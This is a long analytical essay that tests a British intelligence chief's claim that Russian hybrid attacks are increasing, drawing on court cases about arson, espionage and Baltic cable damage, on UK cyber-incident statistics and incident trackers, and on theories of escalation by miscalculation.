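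On the day of the fire, Earl offered the job to Jake Reeves, an online contact in south London who worked at Gatwick airport and needed money for ketamine. Reeves recruited Mensah, whom he knew from college. Mensah brought in Rose and Ugnius Asmena, a 19-year-old who was effectively homeless. Asmena found a driver through his mother. The jury acquitted the driver, who had been accused of knowing what the trip was for.

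The pay was poor. Earl told a psychiatrist that he had received €5,000 in cryptocurrency. Reeves said he was to get £8,000. Mensah said Reeves had offered him £20,000, but there is no evidence that Mensah received any of it. Wagner's people complained that the arson was clumsy and apparently refused to pay the full fee. Privet Bot told Earl to get the place and time of the next fire approved in advance, which suggests that Earl had gone ahead with the first one without final approval.

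The next targets were a restaurant and a wine shop in Mayfair belonging to Yevgeny Chichvarkin, a Russian businessman who had criticised President Putin and the war. Earl had someone film both premises, discussed using explosives and planned to kidnap Chichvarkin so that Russia could imprison him. There were 34 flats above the two businesses. Earl told one contact that he would receive no more than a quarter of the money unless the building burned down completely. Police arrested Earl on 10 April, before anyone could carry out the plan.

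| Defendant | Convictions | Time in custody |
|---|---|---|
| Dylan Earl | Aggravated arson, preparing violence for a foreign power, drug dealing, holding criminal property (all admitted) | 17 years |
| Jake Reeves | Aggravated arson, agreeing to take money from a foreign intelligence service (both admitted) | 12 years |
| Nii Kojo Mensah | Aggravated arson | 9 years |
| Jakeem Rose | Aggravated arson, carrying a knife | 8 years 10 months |
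| Ugnius Asmena | Aggravated arson | 7 years |
| Ashton Evans | Failing to report what he knew about terrorist acts, drug dealing | 9 years |

Each man will also spend a period under supervision after his release. Earl and Reeves were the first people prosecuted under the National Security Act 2023, according to Counter Terrorism Policing's *Men who organised Russia-backed arson at London warehouse jailed*.

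### What the convictions prove about Moscow

The men who started the fire did not know they were working for Russia. Prosecutors accepted that, of the five men involved in the arson, only Earl knew its purpose at the time. The judge ruled that the fire had a terrorist connection whatever the men believed, and that this made the crime somewhat worse for all five. But a court can increase a sentence because a crime served a foreign power only if the offender knew or should have known that it did, so she applied that increase only to Earl.

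The verdicts against Mensah, Rose and Asmena for burning the warehouse don't establish who wanted it burned. The evidence for Wagner's role is mainly Earl's messages and his guilty plea. Earl's lawyer did not dispute that he had acted for a foreign power, so nobody in court had much reason to challenge the Russian connection. Some messages are missing because Earl deleted many and told Evans to do the same.

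The judge did not say who was behind Privet Bot or Lucky Strike, and none of the six defendants was in Russia. Counter Terrorism Policing calls the arson "Russian-ordered", which is fair if it means that an organisation controlled by the Russian leadership commissioned it. The court did not establish that anyone in the Kremlin or an intelligence service had chosen this warehouse or heard of it. But the targets suggest a wider plan. The day after the London fire, Earl told a contact that there was a warehouse in the Czech Republic to burn "for 35 thousand", and nine days later an arsonist attacked a Spanish warehouse belonging to one of the companies hit in Leyton.

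A Bulgarian spy ring in Britain worked more closely with its employer. In March 2025 a London jury convicted three members of conspiring to spy for Russia, and three others had already pleaded guilty. The ring's leader, Orlin Roussev, was sentenced to ten years and eight months in prison. He took instructions from Jan Marsalek, a fugitive Austrian businessman who, prosecutors said, was acting for Russian intelligence. The ring followed journalists around Europe, and Roussev and Marsalek exchanged messages about kidnapping or killing one of them, Christo Grozev, who had exposed Russian intelligence operations.

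Marsalek could not be brought before the court, and neither could the Russian officers whom British police accuse of the 2018 nerve agent attack in Salisbury. Russia does not extradite its citizens. A public inquiry, which could hear secret intelligence in private, concluded in December 2025 that Putin must have authorised the Salisbury attack. In 2021, a Berlin court sentenced Vadim Krasikov to life in prison for shooting dead a Chechen exile in a city park, and concluded that the Russian government had authorised the killing. Krasikov had travelled on official Russian papers in a false name. After Russia recovered him in a prisoner exchange in 2024, the Kremlin admitted that he had worked for the FSB.

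A state leaves much less of that kind of evidence when it hires strangers over Telegram than when it sends its own officer with its own documents. That may be one reason to hire them, along with the price and the number of Russian officers European governments have expelled. These cases make Keast-Butler's reference to "assassination attempts" believable, but they all predate her speech.

### German cases from 2026

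Courts do not always accept the prosecution's account. In August 2026 a Stuttgart court convicted one of three people accused of preparing sabotage against German freight transport for Russian intelligence, and fully acquitted the other two. It sentenced the convicted man, who had a Ukrainian passport, to a year and three months for working as an agent. The Ukrainian site BlackSeaNews (2026) nevertheless headlined its report as a sentence for "those preparing sabotage". Counting all three people arrested as Russian saboteurs would have been wrong in two cases.

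At a trial that began in Düsseldorf on 26 November, a 54-year-old man with Russian and Ukrainian citizenship admitted collecting information for the FSB about a man in Attendorn, a town in western Germany. Prosecutors said the target was thought to work for Ukraine's armed forces, preparing refugees in Poland to go home and fight. The defendant was arrested in March 2026, two months before Keast-Butler's speech. He had been spying since at least November 2025, according to Anews' *Man admits to spying for Russian intelligence in Germany* (2026).

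The defendant said he had acted under pressure but did not explain what kind. If this is true, the FSB controlled him differently from the way Wagner controlled Earl, whose main motive the judge called "simple and ugly greed". A prosecutor thought the surveillance was meant to prepare further operations. That could mean an attempt to recruit or kill the target, and the admission alone does not show which. The hearings continue until January 2027.

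Criminal trials are a slow way to find out whether Russia is "scaling up". In the Leyton case, 19 months passed between the fire and the sentences. Most plots under way when Keast-Butler spoke, if there were any, would not yet have led to a verdict.

### The submarines near Britain's cables

On 9 April 2026 the defence secretary, John Healey, announced that Britain, Norway and other allies had spent more than a month following three Russian submarines in the Atlantic. One was an Akula-class attack submarine, and the other two belonged to GUGI, the Russian defence ministry's directorate for deep-sea research. Healey said GUGI's vessels survey underwater infrastructure in peacetime so that they can sabotage it in a conflict. About 500 British personnel took part in the operation, and aircraft flew more than 450 hours, according to the UK government's *Defence Secretary No9 speech* (2026).

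*UK exposes covert Russian submarine operation in and around UK waters*, a government press release, says personnel "quickly established" that the Akula attack submarine was a decoy. Healey was more cautious with reporters and said it was "likely" a decoy, Breaking Defense reported. While the navy followed the Akula, the GUGI submarines spent time over infrastructure that mattered to Britain and its allies. British forces dropped sonobuoys, floating listening devices that detect submarines, and let the Russian crews know they were being watched.

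Healey said there was "no evidence" of damage to any cable or pipeline. It is less clear what the submarines achieved. The press release says that they went home "having failed to complete their operation in secrecy", which leaves open whether they completed it after being detected. If they had mapped any cables, they would still have the maps. The release also claims that Britain forced the vessels to retreat, but they may have left after a month because they had finished. Healey gave contradictory answers about whether the two GUGI submarines had left, according to Naval Technology's *UK admits Russian submarines operated over subsea cables for a month*, although his prepared text said that they had.

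The vessels' exact location is also unclear. The headline put the operation "in and around UK waters", but according to the release, the vessels had entered international waters in the High North. A coastal state has sovereignty over the sea only up to 12 nautical miles from its shore. In its exclusive economic zone, which extends beyond that limit, it controls resources such as fish and oil, but foreign warships may sail freely. Russian submarines could therefore linger above many of Britain's cables without breaking any obvious law.

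The British government published a photograph of GUGI vessels at their base in northern Russia, but no sonar recordings, tracks or pictures of them near a cable. Russia's embassy in London called the British account "impossible to either believe or verify" and said Russia did not threaten Britain's undersea infrastructure, according to Marine Technology News' *UK Sent Military to Counter Russian Submarine Activity Near Cables*. The embassy is right that outsiders can't verify the account, but there are good reasons to believe it. Norway took part and issued its own statement the same day, and Britain specified the type of submarine and a length of time, both of which Russia could have contradicted. Britain later repeated the account to a diplomatic council on which Russia sits, "in the spirit of transparency and risk reduction", as the Norwegian government's *Joint Statement on Russian submarine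 activity in the Atlantic* records.

According to the press release, the number of Russian vessels "threatening UK waters" had risen by 30% in two years, one of the few official figures that bear directly on an increase. The government didn't give the totals or explain what makes a vessel threatening, and the count may include warships passing through the English Channel. Still, the figure and the month-long operation fit Keast-Butler's description of Russian activity on the seabed, which was about intent and capability, not broken cables.

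### The *Eagle S* and the *Fitburg*

Ships have damaged cables in the Baltic. Finland has brought two crews to court, with different results so far.

| | *Eagle S* | *Fitburg* |
|---|---|---|
| Date | 25 December 2024 | 31 December 2025 |
| Ship | Tanker carrying Russian oil, flag of the Cook Islands | Cargo ship from St Petersburg to Haifa, flag of St Vincent and the Grenadines |
| Distance it dragged its anchor | About 90 km | About 130 km |
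| Damage | One power cable and four telecommunications cables | Two telecommunications cables |
| Device that holds the anchor | Failed, according to the first court | Working |
| Result by November 2026 | No verdict on guilt | Two convictions, open to appeal |

The *Eagle S* belongs to what Finland calls Russia's shadow fleet, the tankers that carry Russian oil despite sanctions. Its officers said a faulty winch had let the anchor drop unnoticed. Prosecutors lacked firm evidence that anyone had dropped it on purpose and based the charges on gross negligence over the winch's condition, according to a Reuters report carried by gCaptain. A case summary in the CML CMI Database, a collection of maritime judgments, describes the charge as intentional damage, but WorldECR's *Finnish court says it can't prosecute crew of Russian-linked ship*, like the Reuters report, says prosecutors did not allege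 intent.

In October 2025 the Helsinki District Court found that the securing mechanism had failed and dismissed the case without deciding whether the officers were guilty. The cables lay in Finland's exclusive economic zone. Under Article 97 of the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, if a collision or other "incident of navigation" happens there, only the ship's flag state or the sailor's home country may prosecute. States adopted the rule after a 1927 judgment let Turkey try a French officer over a collision on the high seas. It protects crews from prosecution in whichever country their accident affects, but here it meant that only the Cook Islands, Georgia or India could try the officers for breaking Finland's cables.

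The Helsinki Court of Appeal unanimously overturned the decision on 27 August 2026. It accepted that the anchor's fall could have been an accident. But when the Finnish authorities contacted the ship after the first cable broke, the crew gave them false information about the anchors. The ship then continued without slowing down and damaged four more cables. The judges held that dragging the anchor for more than three further hours could no longer count as an incident of navigation. Finnish courts could hear the case because the damage had consequences in Finland.

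The officers have a respectable counterargument, because the lawyers who drafted the earlier treaty rule in 1956 gave damage to a submarine cable as an example of an incident of navigation. The appeal judges acknowledged this but said it did not change their view. Johannes Ipsen's *Has the Eagle Landed?* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) discusses the case's wider consequences for cable protection.

The officers and the shipping company have asked Finland's Supreme Court to hear an appeal. LB.ua's *операція проти судна Eagle S обійшлася Фінляндії майже в 14 млн євро* (2026) ("The operation against the Eagle S cost Finland almost €14 million", though this headline figure is ten times the one in the article's text) reported that they were still waiting for an answer in late October. The Record's *Finland appeals court revives case against Eagle S Officers over cable breaks* noted that the three officers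 have left Finland, so they may be absent even if the case returns to the District Court.

The evidence against the crew of the *Fitburg* was stronger. The anchor was up when the ship left St Petersburg, and the device holding it worked. Someone lowered the anchor before the ship left Russian waters, according to PortNews' *Finnish court jails Russian captain and Azerbaijani bosun for Baltic cable damage*. The ship then dragged its chain and part of the anchor across nine cables and a gas pipeline, and kept going for about two hours after the Finnish authorities first contacted it.

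On 5 November 2026 the District Court convicted the captain, Andrei Maksimenko, and the boatswain, Vusal Majidov, of aggravated sabotage. It sentenced Maksimenko to three and a half years and Majidov to two years and ten months, and ordered them to pay about €1.9 million together. Both denied wrongdoing, and Maksimenko plans to appeal. The court found that both men must have known the anchor was dragging. The indictment did not allege that Maksimenko had explicitly ordered it lowered, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Russian captain among 2 crew found guilty by Finnish court* (2026).

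That finding concerns the crew's knowledge and is weak evidence of their motive. Under Finnish law, people can cause damage intentionally without wanting it, if they regard it as certain or quite probable. A captain who keeps going to save time and money could be guilty on that basis, as could one following orders from Russian intelligence.

### Accident or sabotage

Most cable breaks are accidents. Cables around the world suffer roughly 150 to 200 faults a year, and the industry attributes about 70 to 80 per cent of them to fishing and anchors. The Gulf of Finland is shallow, narrow and busy, and sanctions have brought in many old, poorly maintained tankers with inexperienced crews. More such ships would mean more dropped anchors, even without orders from Moscow. In January 2025 The Washington Post reported that American and European intelligence officials were inclined to blame accidents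 for the recent damage in the Baltic, including the damage caused by the *Eagle S*.

Those who suspect sabotage reply that worldwide averages cannot explain why ships with Russian connections damaged cables in one small sea so often in such a short time. They also doubt that a crew could drag an 11-tonne anchor for hours without noticing. Dragging an anchor is an attractive method of sabotage because it looks like an accident and the crew can blame a faulty winch.

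The first part of the reply is weaker than it looks because ships leaving Russian ports make up much of the traffic in the Gulf of Finland, so many accidental breaks there would also involve a ship with a Russian connection. The second part is better, and the two Finnish cases support it to different degrees. The appeal judges in the *Eagle S* case thought the damage could have started by accident, but that this could not excuse what the crew did afterwards. In the *Fitburg* case, a faulty lock cannot explain why the anchor was in the water.

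A third possibility, between accident and sabotage, is that crews know they may be cutting cables and do not care. This would fit both Finnish cases. The ships would then be a danger to Finland and their operators would be liable for a great deal of money, but the damage would not be part of a Russian campaign.

The September 2022 explosions that wrecked the Nord Stream gas pipelines are a reason not to name a culprit too early. Many Western commentators suspected Russia at first. German prosecutors now accuse Serhii Kuznietsov, a former Ukrainian army officer, of leading the attack, and his trial opened in Hamburg on 14 October 2026. They say he and others set off at least four bombs 70 to 80 metres down (Associated Press, *German court rejects bid to end Ukrainian ex-officer's trial*, 2026). Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, has denied that his country was involved.

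Prosecutors in London could connect the Leyton fire with Wagner because they had Earl's messages. A similar exchange between a ship's officer and a Russian handler would do much to settle the argument over the Baltic cables, but prosecutors have not made one public in either Finnish case.

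## What incident counts show about an increase

Keast-Butler said that Russia "is scaling up its daily hybrid activity", which means both that Russia is doing more than before and that it does something every day. Trials come too slowly to test either claim. A count of incidents could test them only if it separated Russia from other attackers, kept one definition from year to year and dated each incident by when it happened. Several organisations publish running totals of cyberattacks or suspected sabotage, but no public count meets all three conditions.

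### What the NCSC counts

The most authoritative British figures come from the NCSC, which publishes them each autumn for the year to 31 August. Organisations report attacks to the NCSC, whose staff decide which ones need their help and grade those by severity. The NCSC calls incidents in the top three categories "nationally significant". According to Insurance Times, an attack qualifies if it has a serious impact on a large organisation or on government, or poses a considerable risk to central government or essential services. An incident can therefore be nationally significant before the intruder has damaged anything.

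An incident's grade does not depend on who the attacker is. The trade association techUK's summary, *NCSC Annual Review*, cites the 2025 attack on the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover as an example of severe and prolonged disruption. Criminal hackers claimed that attack, and it is not evidence of Russian state action.

The totals also leave out Russian attacks on other countries, because the centre counts attacks on British organisations. They therefore exclude the most destructive Russian operation of the period, the attack on Polish energy sites. The centre's 2026 review does discuss that attack, as the Ukrainian site Новини.LIVE reported in *Росія та Китай посилять кібератаки за допомогою ШІ до 2028 року* ("Russia and China will step up cyberattacks with the help of AI by 2028").

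| Year to 31 August | Reports received | Incidents needing the NCSC's help | Nationally significant | Share of incidents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 1,957 | 430 | 89 | 21% |
| 2025 | 1,727 | 429 | 204 | 48% |
| 2026 | 1,831 | 337 | 80 | 24% |

### The record year and the fall

Infosecurity Magazine's *UK* (2025) described the 2025 figure of 204 upper-category incidents as the highest ever and a 130% increase. The centre helped with almost exactly as many incidents in total as in the year before, but its staff placed more of them in the upper categories.

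Of the 115 additional incidents, 109 were in the third category, just above the dividing line, where staff being slightly stricter or more generous can change whether an incident counts. "Highly significant" incidents, the second most serious category, rose from 12 to 18. Attacks may really have become more serious in 2025, but a change in how staff applied the categories could also have produced much of the increase.

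A year later the number fell by 61%, from 204 to 80. The centre's page *7 things we learned* (2026) gives a wider total of 337 incidents, which also fell, by about a fifth. ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’* (2026) reported the 80 without comparing it with the previous year's figure. Martin's *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (2026) led with a forecast by the NCSC's head, Richard Horne, and didn't mention the fall either.

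Horne's forecast rests on AI's ability to find old flaws in software quickly. Software companies were already fixing far more flaws than before, but experts had not yet seen attackers exploit more of them. He may be right about the coming months, but his reasoning would apply to criminals and every hostile state, and does not depend on any decision in Moscow.

When Keast-Butler spoke in May 2026, the latest annual figure was the record 204, which seemed to support her claim. The review published on 3 November covered the nine months before her speech and the three months after it, and reported a lower total. Russian attacks could still have increased if criminals and other states carried out fewer, but the published totals don't show whether that happened.

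### Four incidents a week

In April 2026, Horne said the centre was handling four nationally significant incidents a week. The Record's *UK cyber agency handling four major incidents a week* (2026) reported that the rate had held fairly steady since October and that hostile governments were now behind most of the incidents.

A rate of four nationally significant incidents a week matches the average of 3.9 in the year to August 2025, but it is very hard to reconcile with the average of 1.5 in the following year. At four a week, the centre would have handled 120 incidents in the 30 weeks from the start of September 2025 to the end of March 2026, one and a half times the number it later reported for the full year.

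Horne may have been repeating the average from the last annual review. Staff may also grade an incident highly at first and lower the grade once they know more, which would make a running total higher than the final one. Or the centre may have changed its threshold or begun to count related break-ins as one incident. Reports of the two figures do not explain the gap, so the fall from 204 to 80 may not mean that attacks fell by that much.

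The gap also weakens Horne's most useful point. If the overall rate was steady and states were responsible for a growing share, then state attacks must have been increasing. That doesn't follow if the total fell from 204 to 80. If states were behind 60% of the 80 incidents, that would be 48, an increase only if they had been behind less than a quarter of the 204 the year before. Even if states were behind all 80, their number of attacks would have risen only if their earlier share was below 40%.

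### Attacks on critical infrastructure

In a lecture on 17 June 2026 at the Royal United Services Institute, a London defence think tank, Horne said the centre had managed more than 200 incidents affecting critical national infrastructure and its "supporting ecosystem", and that it believed about 75% of them were linked to states. This total covers a different period and a different set of victims from the 204 nationally significant incidents.

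News organisations disagreed about the period in which the 200 incidents occurred. Computer Weekly's *Hostile states launched 200 attacks on UK infrastructure in five months* (2026) put them all between January and May 2026, and its headline blamed states for every one. Professional Security's *RUSI Annual Security Lecture 2026, comment* (2026) and Infosecurity Magazine's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber-Attacks on UK Critical Infrastructure, NCSC Warns* (2026) both give the period as June 2025 to May 2026. The host institute, RUSI, also describes the figure as covering the year to May. The longer period is almost certainly correct, which would mean an average of about 17 incidents a month rather than 40.

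The coverage also used stronger wording. Horne spoke of incidents "believed to be linked to state actors", but The Record's *Hostile states behind three-quarters of attacks on Britain's critical infrastructure* (2026) opened by calling the states "responsible". Horne's phrase allows for doubt about who was behind an incident, and for groups with loose ties to a government. State hackers, like criminals, often get in through unpatched software on internet-facing systems, so the method of entry may not reveal who they are.

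Three-quarters of 200 is about 150 incidents, or three a week. The states Horne had in mind included China and Iran as well as Russia, and he did not divide the total among them. The 2026 annual review calls China the most sophisticated and sustained cyber challenge to Britain and Russia the most brazen threat, but these descriptions don't show how many incidents each country caused. Victims notice a brazen attacker more easily than a careful one, so Russia's share of the incidents the centre knows about could well be larger than its share of all break-ins.

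Even if Russia had carried out all 150, they would average one every two and a half days. Keast-Butler therefore cannot have meant only serious incidents at British infrastructure organisations when she said "daily", unless GCHQ knows of many that the NCSC did not manage. She was more likely including smaller acts, such as scanning networks for weaknesses or spreading false stories, along with activity elsewhere in Europe. If so, her claim is easy to believe but much weaker.

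Many of the 200 were probably fairly minor. The centre recorded only 80 nationally significant incidents across the whole economy in the year to August 2026, and the two periods overlap by nine months. Horne said his staff were regularly stopping breaches "before their intent becomes clear". In those cases nobody can say whether the intruder meant to steal information or prepare for sabotage.

Horne's total does not show an increase, because the reports of his lecture contain no comparable figure for the previous year.

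### What British victims report

Two other British sources depend less on the NCSC's judgement. The Information Commissioner's Office, the data protection regulator, recorded 1,371 cyber incidents between July and September 2026 (Martin, 2026, *Record number of cyber incidents reported to UK privacy regulator*). That was the highest number for any three-month period, or about 15 a day.

British law requires organisations to tell the regulator about breaches of personal data that put people at risk. The people who deal with these attacks mostly blamed criminals who steal data and threaten to publish it. An attack that stopped a turbine without touching personal data would not have to appear in the regulator's figures. The record is good evidence that extortion is growing, but it provides almost no information about Russian sabotage.

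The government's Cyber Security Breaches Survey asks businesses and charities whether they have suffered a breach or attack, so it includes incidents that victims never reported. In the 2025/26 survey, 43% of businesses said they had suffered one. ITPro's *'Depressingly familiar'* (2026) noted that the level had stayed constant after falling the year before. The proportion hit by ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays, fell from 3% to 1%.

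The survey can detect a broad change in ordinary cybercrime, but it is poorly suited to detecting espionage, because a company that has not noticed an intruder will report none. The large Polish heating plant could have done so for at least part of 2025, when hackers were already inside its network. Phishing, in which attackers send deceptive messages to steal passwords or money, affected 38% of businesses and accounts for most of the total, so a small change in Russian intelligence activity would not be noticeable in that total.

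### The Associated Press tracker

The Associated Press (AP) keeps a list that is closer to what Keast-Butler was describing. It covers physical and digital acts in Europe that Western officials have blamed on Russia, groups linked to Russia, or Russia's ally Belarus. The entries range from cyberattacks and propaganda to arson and plots to kill people.

By April 2026 the list included more than 155 incidents since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. That is about three a month, or one every ten days. One incident a day over the same period would have totaled about 1,500.

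This does not refute Keast-Butler, because the list includes only incidents that somebody detected and an official publicly attributed to Russia. Horne's figures give some idea of how much that leaves out. The NCSC dealt with about 150 state-linked incidents at British infrastructure organisations and their suppliers in a single year, nearly as many as AP had listed for all of Europe in four. Not all of the British incidents were Russian, but the authorities have named hardly any of them. AP's list is consistent with daily activity if governments publicise one Russian act in ten but not if they publicise half, and nobody outside the agencies knows the real proportion.

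It is also hard to say what counts as one incident. If a hacker group overloads dozens of websites over several weeks, a compiler could record one campaign or dozens of attacks. The Polish operation hit about 30 wind and solar farms in a day, and could likewise be counted as one incident or about 30. In July 2024, parcels containing incendiary devices caught fire at freight sites in Germany, Britain and Poland. Western officials blamed Russian military intelligence for what seems to have been one operation, but police in each country had a separate fire to investigate.

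The list's growth doesn't reliably show the pace of attacks. The list grew from 59 incidents in March 2025 to 145 that December, then gained only about ten more by April 2026. Attacks had not nearly stopped over the winter, since hackers struck Poland in that period. Reporters also add older cases as officials disclose them. The attack on the Swedish heating plant took place in 2025, but the minister revealed it only in April 2026.

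### What researchers found

Researchers have tried to address this problem by sorting incidents by the year they happened. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), an American think tank, published its count in March 2025 in *Russia's Shadow War Against the West*. The International Institute for Strategic Studies (IISS) in London followed in August with *The Scale of Russian Sabotage Operations Against Europe's Critical Infrastructure*. AP has also given yearly figures for the plots on its list that involved arson or explosives.

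| Compiler | What it counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| CSIS | Russian attacks in Europe, mostly physical | 3 in 2022, 12 in 2023, 34 in 2024 |
| IISS | Confirmed and suspected Russian sabotage | Almost four times as many in 2024 as in 2023 |
| AP | Arson and explosives plots that officials linked to Russia | 1 in 2023, 26 in 2024, 6 in 2025 (by December) |

All the counts show a steep rise between 2023 and 2024, but they differ on how steep. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because they rely on much the same press reports and official statements. The numbers are also small. If CSIS had missed six attacks in 2023, the 2024 total would be a little under double the 2023 total, rather than nearly triple.

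The compilers' rules also affect the totals. The IISS includes suspected sabotage, which makes its list more complete but means that some incidents on it may turn out to be accidents or ordinary crimes. CSIS treated damage to Baltic cables as attacks, so it counted ships' anchors among the weapons Russia used. The Finnish appeal judges later accepted that the anchor of the *Eagle S* could have fallen by accident on Christmas Day 2024. No court has established the facts needed to decide whether that case belongs on a list of Russian attacks. With only 34 incidents in the year, a few decisions about which incidents to count would visibly change the trend.

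AP's figures show a sharp fall in 2025. Part of the fall may be real, since Norway's security service also saw a slight decline in sabotage and disruptive activity across Europe that year. European police had arrested many of the people involved in earlier plots, and Russia may have found it harder to recruit others. Moscow may also have shifted from arson to hacking or drones, in which case fewer fires would not mean less hybrid activity overall.

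But counts for recent years are too low, because police may keep a plot secret while they look for accomplices, and prosecutors may not mention Russia until they bring charges. The German authorities arrested the man in the Attendorn case in March 2026, so a list compiled in December 2025 could not have included him, even though he had been spying since at least that November. The count for 2025 will probably grow for several years, though it would have to more than quadruple to match 2024.

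The CSIS and IISS reports came out in 2025, so they don't cover the months before Keast-Butler spoke. They support a claim that Russia scaled up its sabotage in Europe between 2022 and 2024. But she used the present tense, and the public lists of incidents for spring 2026 are too short and incomplete to test what she said.

### Why a count can rise

Incident counts can rise even without more attacks, because of better detection, more disclosure or wider definitions. Several of these changes have happened at once.

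Detection has improved in Britain. The NCSC's Early Warning service alerts organisations to signs of a break-in on their systems. Enrolment rose by 52% in the year to August 2026, according to techUK, and the service notified 8,500 organisations of suspected break-ins, some of which would otherwise have gone unnoticed. With more organisations enrolled, the NCSC should have learned of more incidents even if attackers' behaviour had not changed, and reports did rise by 6%. Better detection should also have pushed up the number of incidents that needed the centre's help, so the fall in that number is harder to explain away.

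Governments also disclose more than they used to. In December 2025, Denmark publicly blamed Russia for the first time for cyberattacks like the one on the waterworks, and an identical attack in 2022 might never have appeared on a public list. This affects counts of cyberattacks more than counts of fires, because passers-by can't see a hack, and the victim and the government can usually keep it secret.

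Definitions have also widened. The British government classed data centres as critical national infrastructure in September 2024, so a break-in at one now counts as an attack on infrastructure. Horne's "supporting ecosystem" also includes suppliers, and it is unclear how far it extends. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill extends regulation to more sectors and requires companies to report more kinds of incident, which will raise future totals whatever Russia does. Elsewhere in Europe, drone sightings closed several airports in autumn 2025. Counting every sighting would show a large increase, although police often could not confirm who had flown the drone, or even that there had been one.

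None of this fully accounts for the rise in recorded sabotage up to 2024, and the most likely explanation for most of that rise is that there were more attacks. A burning warehouse is difficult to miss, and journalists were already looking for Russian retaliation in 2022. Investigators may have failed to connect some early fires with Russia, but they would have had to overlook a great many for there to have been no real increase. The court cases also suggest that attacks increased. Wagner's Telegram channel was publicly recruiting people in Europe by 2023, and Earl's messages show that his handlers had targets in more than one country.

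There is no comparable evidence for 2026. The British government reported a 30% increase in Russian vessels threatening British waters, but that figure covers two years and only one kind of activity. Keast-Butler may have based her claim on attempts that GCHQ blocked or on operations that no government has disclosed, neither of which would appear in a public count.

The NCSC could make the claim much easier to test by publishing yearly counts of the incidents it links to Russia, dated by when each break-in began, and noting any change of definition. GCHQ has good reason to keep exact totals secret, but Horne has already disclosed the share of infrastructure incidents linked to states as a group. Rounded figures for Russia alone, covering the latest year and the year before, would reveal only a little more.

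## How hybrid attacks could lead to war by miscalculation

A war by miscalculation starts because a leader acts on a wrong belief about what an opponent intends, will tolerate or will do in response. Keast-Butler evidently thinks intelligence can make such mistakes less likely, since she said GCHQ's work helps to "illuminate and manage that risk", according to the text in ThePrint. Researchers have studied the danger since the early Cold War and disagree about whether attacks below the threshold of war increase it or give rivals a safer way to fight.

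### How a small attack could grow

An attack may do far more harm than its planners intended. In June 2017 the GRU hid destructive software, later called NotPetya, in an update to a Ukrainian accounting program, and it spread well beyond Ukraine. *Cyber Operations as Imperfect Tools of Escalation* (Borghard and Lonergan, 2019) puts the damage at about $10 billion, including $300 million each at the shipping company Maersk and the delivery company FedEx. No government treated the attack as an act of war. But if one of the parcels that caught fire at European freight sites in July 2024 had brought down an aircraft over a city, European leaders would have had to respond to mass deaths that Moscow may never have wanted.

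A proxy may also exceed its orders. Dylan Earl's group apparently burned the Leyton warehouse before Wagner had given final approval. *Implausible Deniability and Escalation in the Gray Zone* (Sukin and Hedgecock, 2026) explains that a state which works through others cannot fully control them, and that outsiders cannot tell how much it directed. Moscow also habitually denies the operations it orders, so if a proxy killed a family without permission, London would have little reason to believe a truthful Russian denial.

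Spying can look like preparation for an attack because both begin with the same work. According to Borghard and Lonergan, planners at US Cyber Command judged in 2009–10 that finding and locating a target made up the first 90 per cent of reconnaissance, defence and attack alike. *Preparing the Cyber Battlefield* (2020), by Buchanan and Cunningham, examines the resulting danger using a crisis between the United States and China. An intruder may enter a military network only to get early warning of an attack, but the defender may conclude that an attack is coming and strike first. Sometimes the intruder is in fact preparing an attack. At the large Polish heating plant, intruders had quiet access for months before they launched a wiper, which is malware designed to destroy data.

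Russian officers face the same problem when they find intruders from Britain's National Cyber Force. The stakes are highest when nuclear weapons are involved. *Cyber Warfare & Inadvertent Escalation* describes how a nuclear state could mistake spying, or malware that spread by accident, for an attempt to disable its deterrent.

A government may blame the wrong state for a cyberattack. An article in War on the Rocks points out that it is hard to identify an attacker quickly and confidently enough to retaliate. Some attackers leave false clues. The GRU's hackers disrupted the opening of the 2018 Winter Olympics in South Korea with malware that contained traces pointing to North Korea. South Korea did not retaliate, but a government that had to decide within hours, during a military crisis, might not wait for the forensic work.

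Finally, a state may cross a limit because nobody stated it. Slides from the Hoover Institution (2020) quote a definition of a threshold as "a negotiated, declared, or tacitly understood delimiter" between lesser measures and major conflict. Tacit thresholds are risky because each side may understand them differently. If Russia cut four cables and NATO only protested, Russian planners could reasonably expect another protest after a fifth cut, while the allies might have decided that five cuts together amounted to an armed attack.

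### Threats, fear and misperception

Some of this danger may be deliberate. The American economist Thomas Schelling asked how a nuclear state could threaten an equally armed opponent over a limited dispute, when carrying out the threat would be suicidal. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, Schelling (1980) answered with "the threat that leaves something to chance". A state can take steps that might lead to a war it has not chosen, and let the opponent decide whether to keep running the risk.

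Schelling later illustrated the idea with two quarrelling climbers roped together beside a crevasse, as History News Network's *Nuclear Deterrence and Things Left to Chance* explains. Neither can credibly threaten to jump, because both would die. But one can move closer to the slippery edge, and the other may give in for fear of an accident.

Moscow may be using hybrid attacks to make Europeans fear a wider war and stop arming Ukraine. Metreweli's view that Russia is trying to deter Ukraine's supporters fits that explanation. Russia's secrecy fits it less well, since a threat works only if people know who is making it. But if Europeans strongly suspect Russia without being certain, the attacks might still frighten them while Russia avoids punishment.

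*The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (Schelling, 1958) describes an armed householder who meets an armed burglar at night. Both would prefer the burglar to leave, but each may shoot because he fears that the other is about to. Each also knows that the other is afraid, which makes shooting first more tempting. This reasoning applies only weakly to most hybrid activity, because a severed cable gives neither side a reason to fire immediately. It would matter much more if Russian and NATO forces were already on alert and each side thought the other could disable its communications.

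In *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976), the political scientist Robert Jervis argued that leaders fit new information into what they already believe and tend to see other governments as more centralised and deliberate than they are. European officials who expect sabotage may therefore conclude that a dropped anchor was part of a plan, and Russian officials who expect a Western plot may believe a forged transcript about Kaliningrad.

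Jervis also compared two explanations of how conflicts grow. In one, an aggressor keeps going because nobody stops it. In the other, each side takes measures it considers defensive but its opponent considers threatening. Firmness helps in the first situation and makes the second worse, while reassurance has the opposite effect. Metreweli tried to provide both reassurance and firmness when she told Moscow that Britain did not want Russia's strategic defeat and told her audience to prepare for confrontation.

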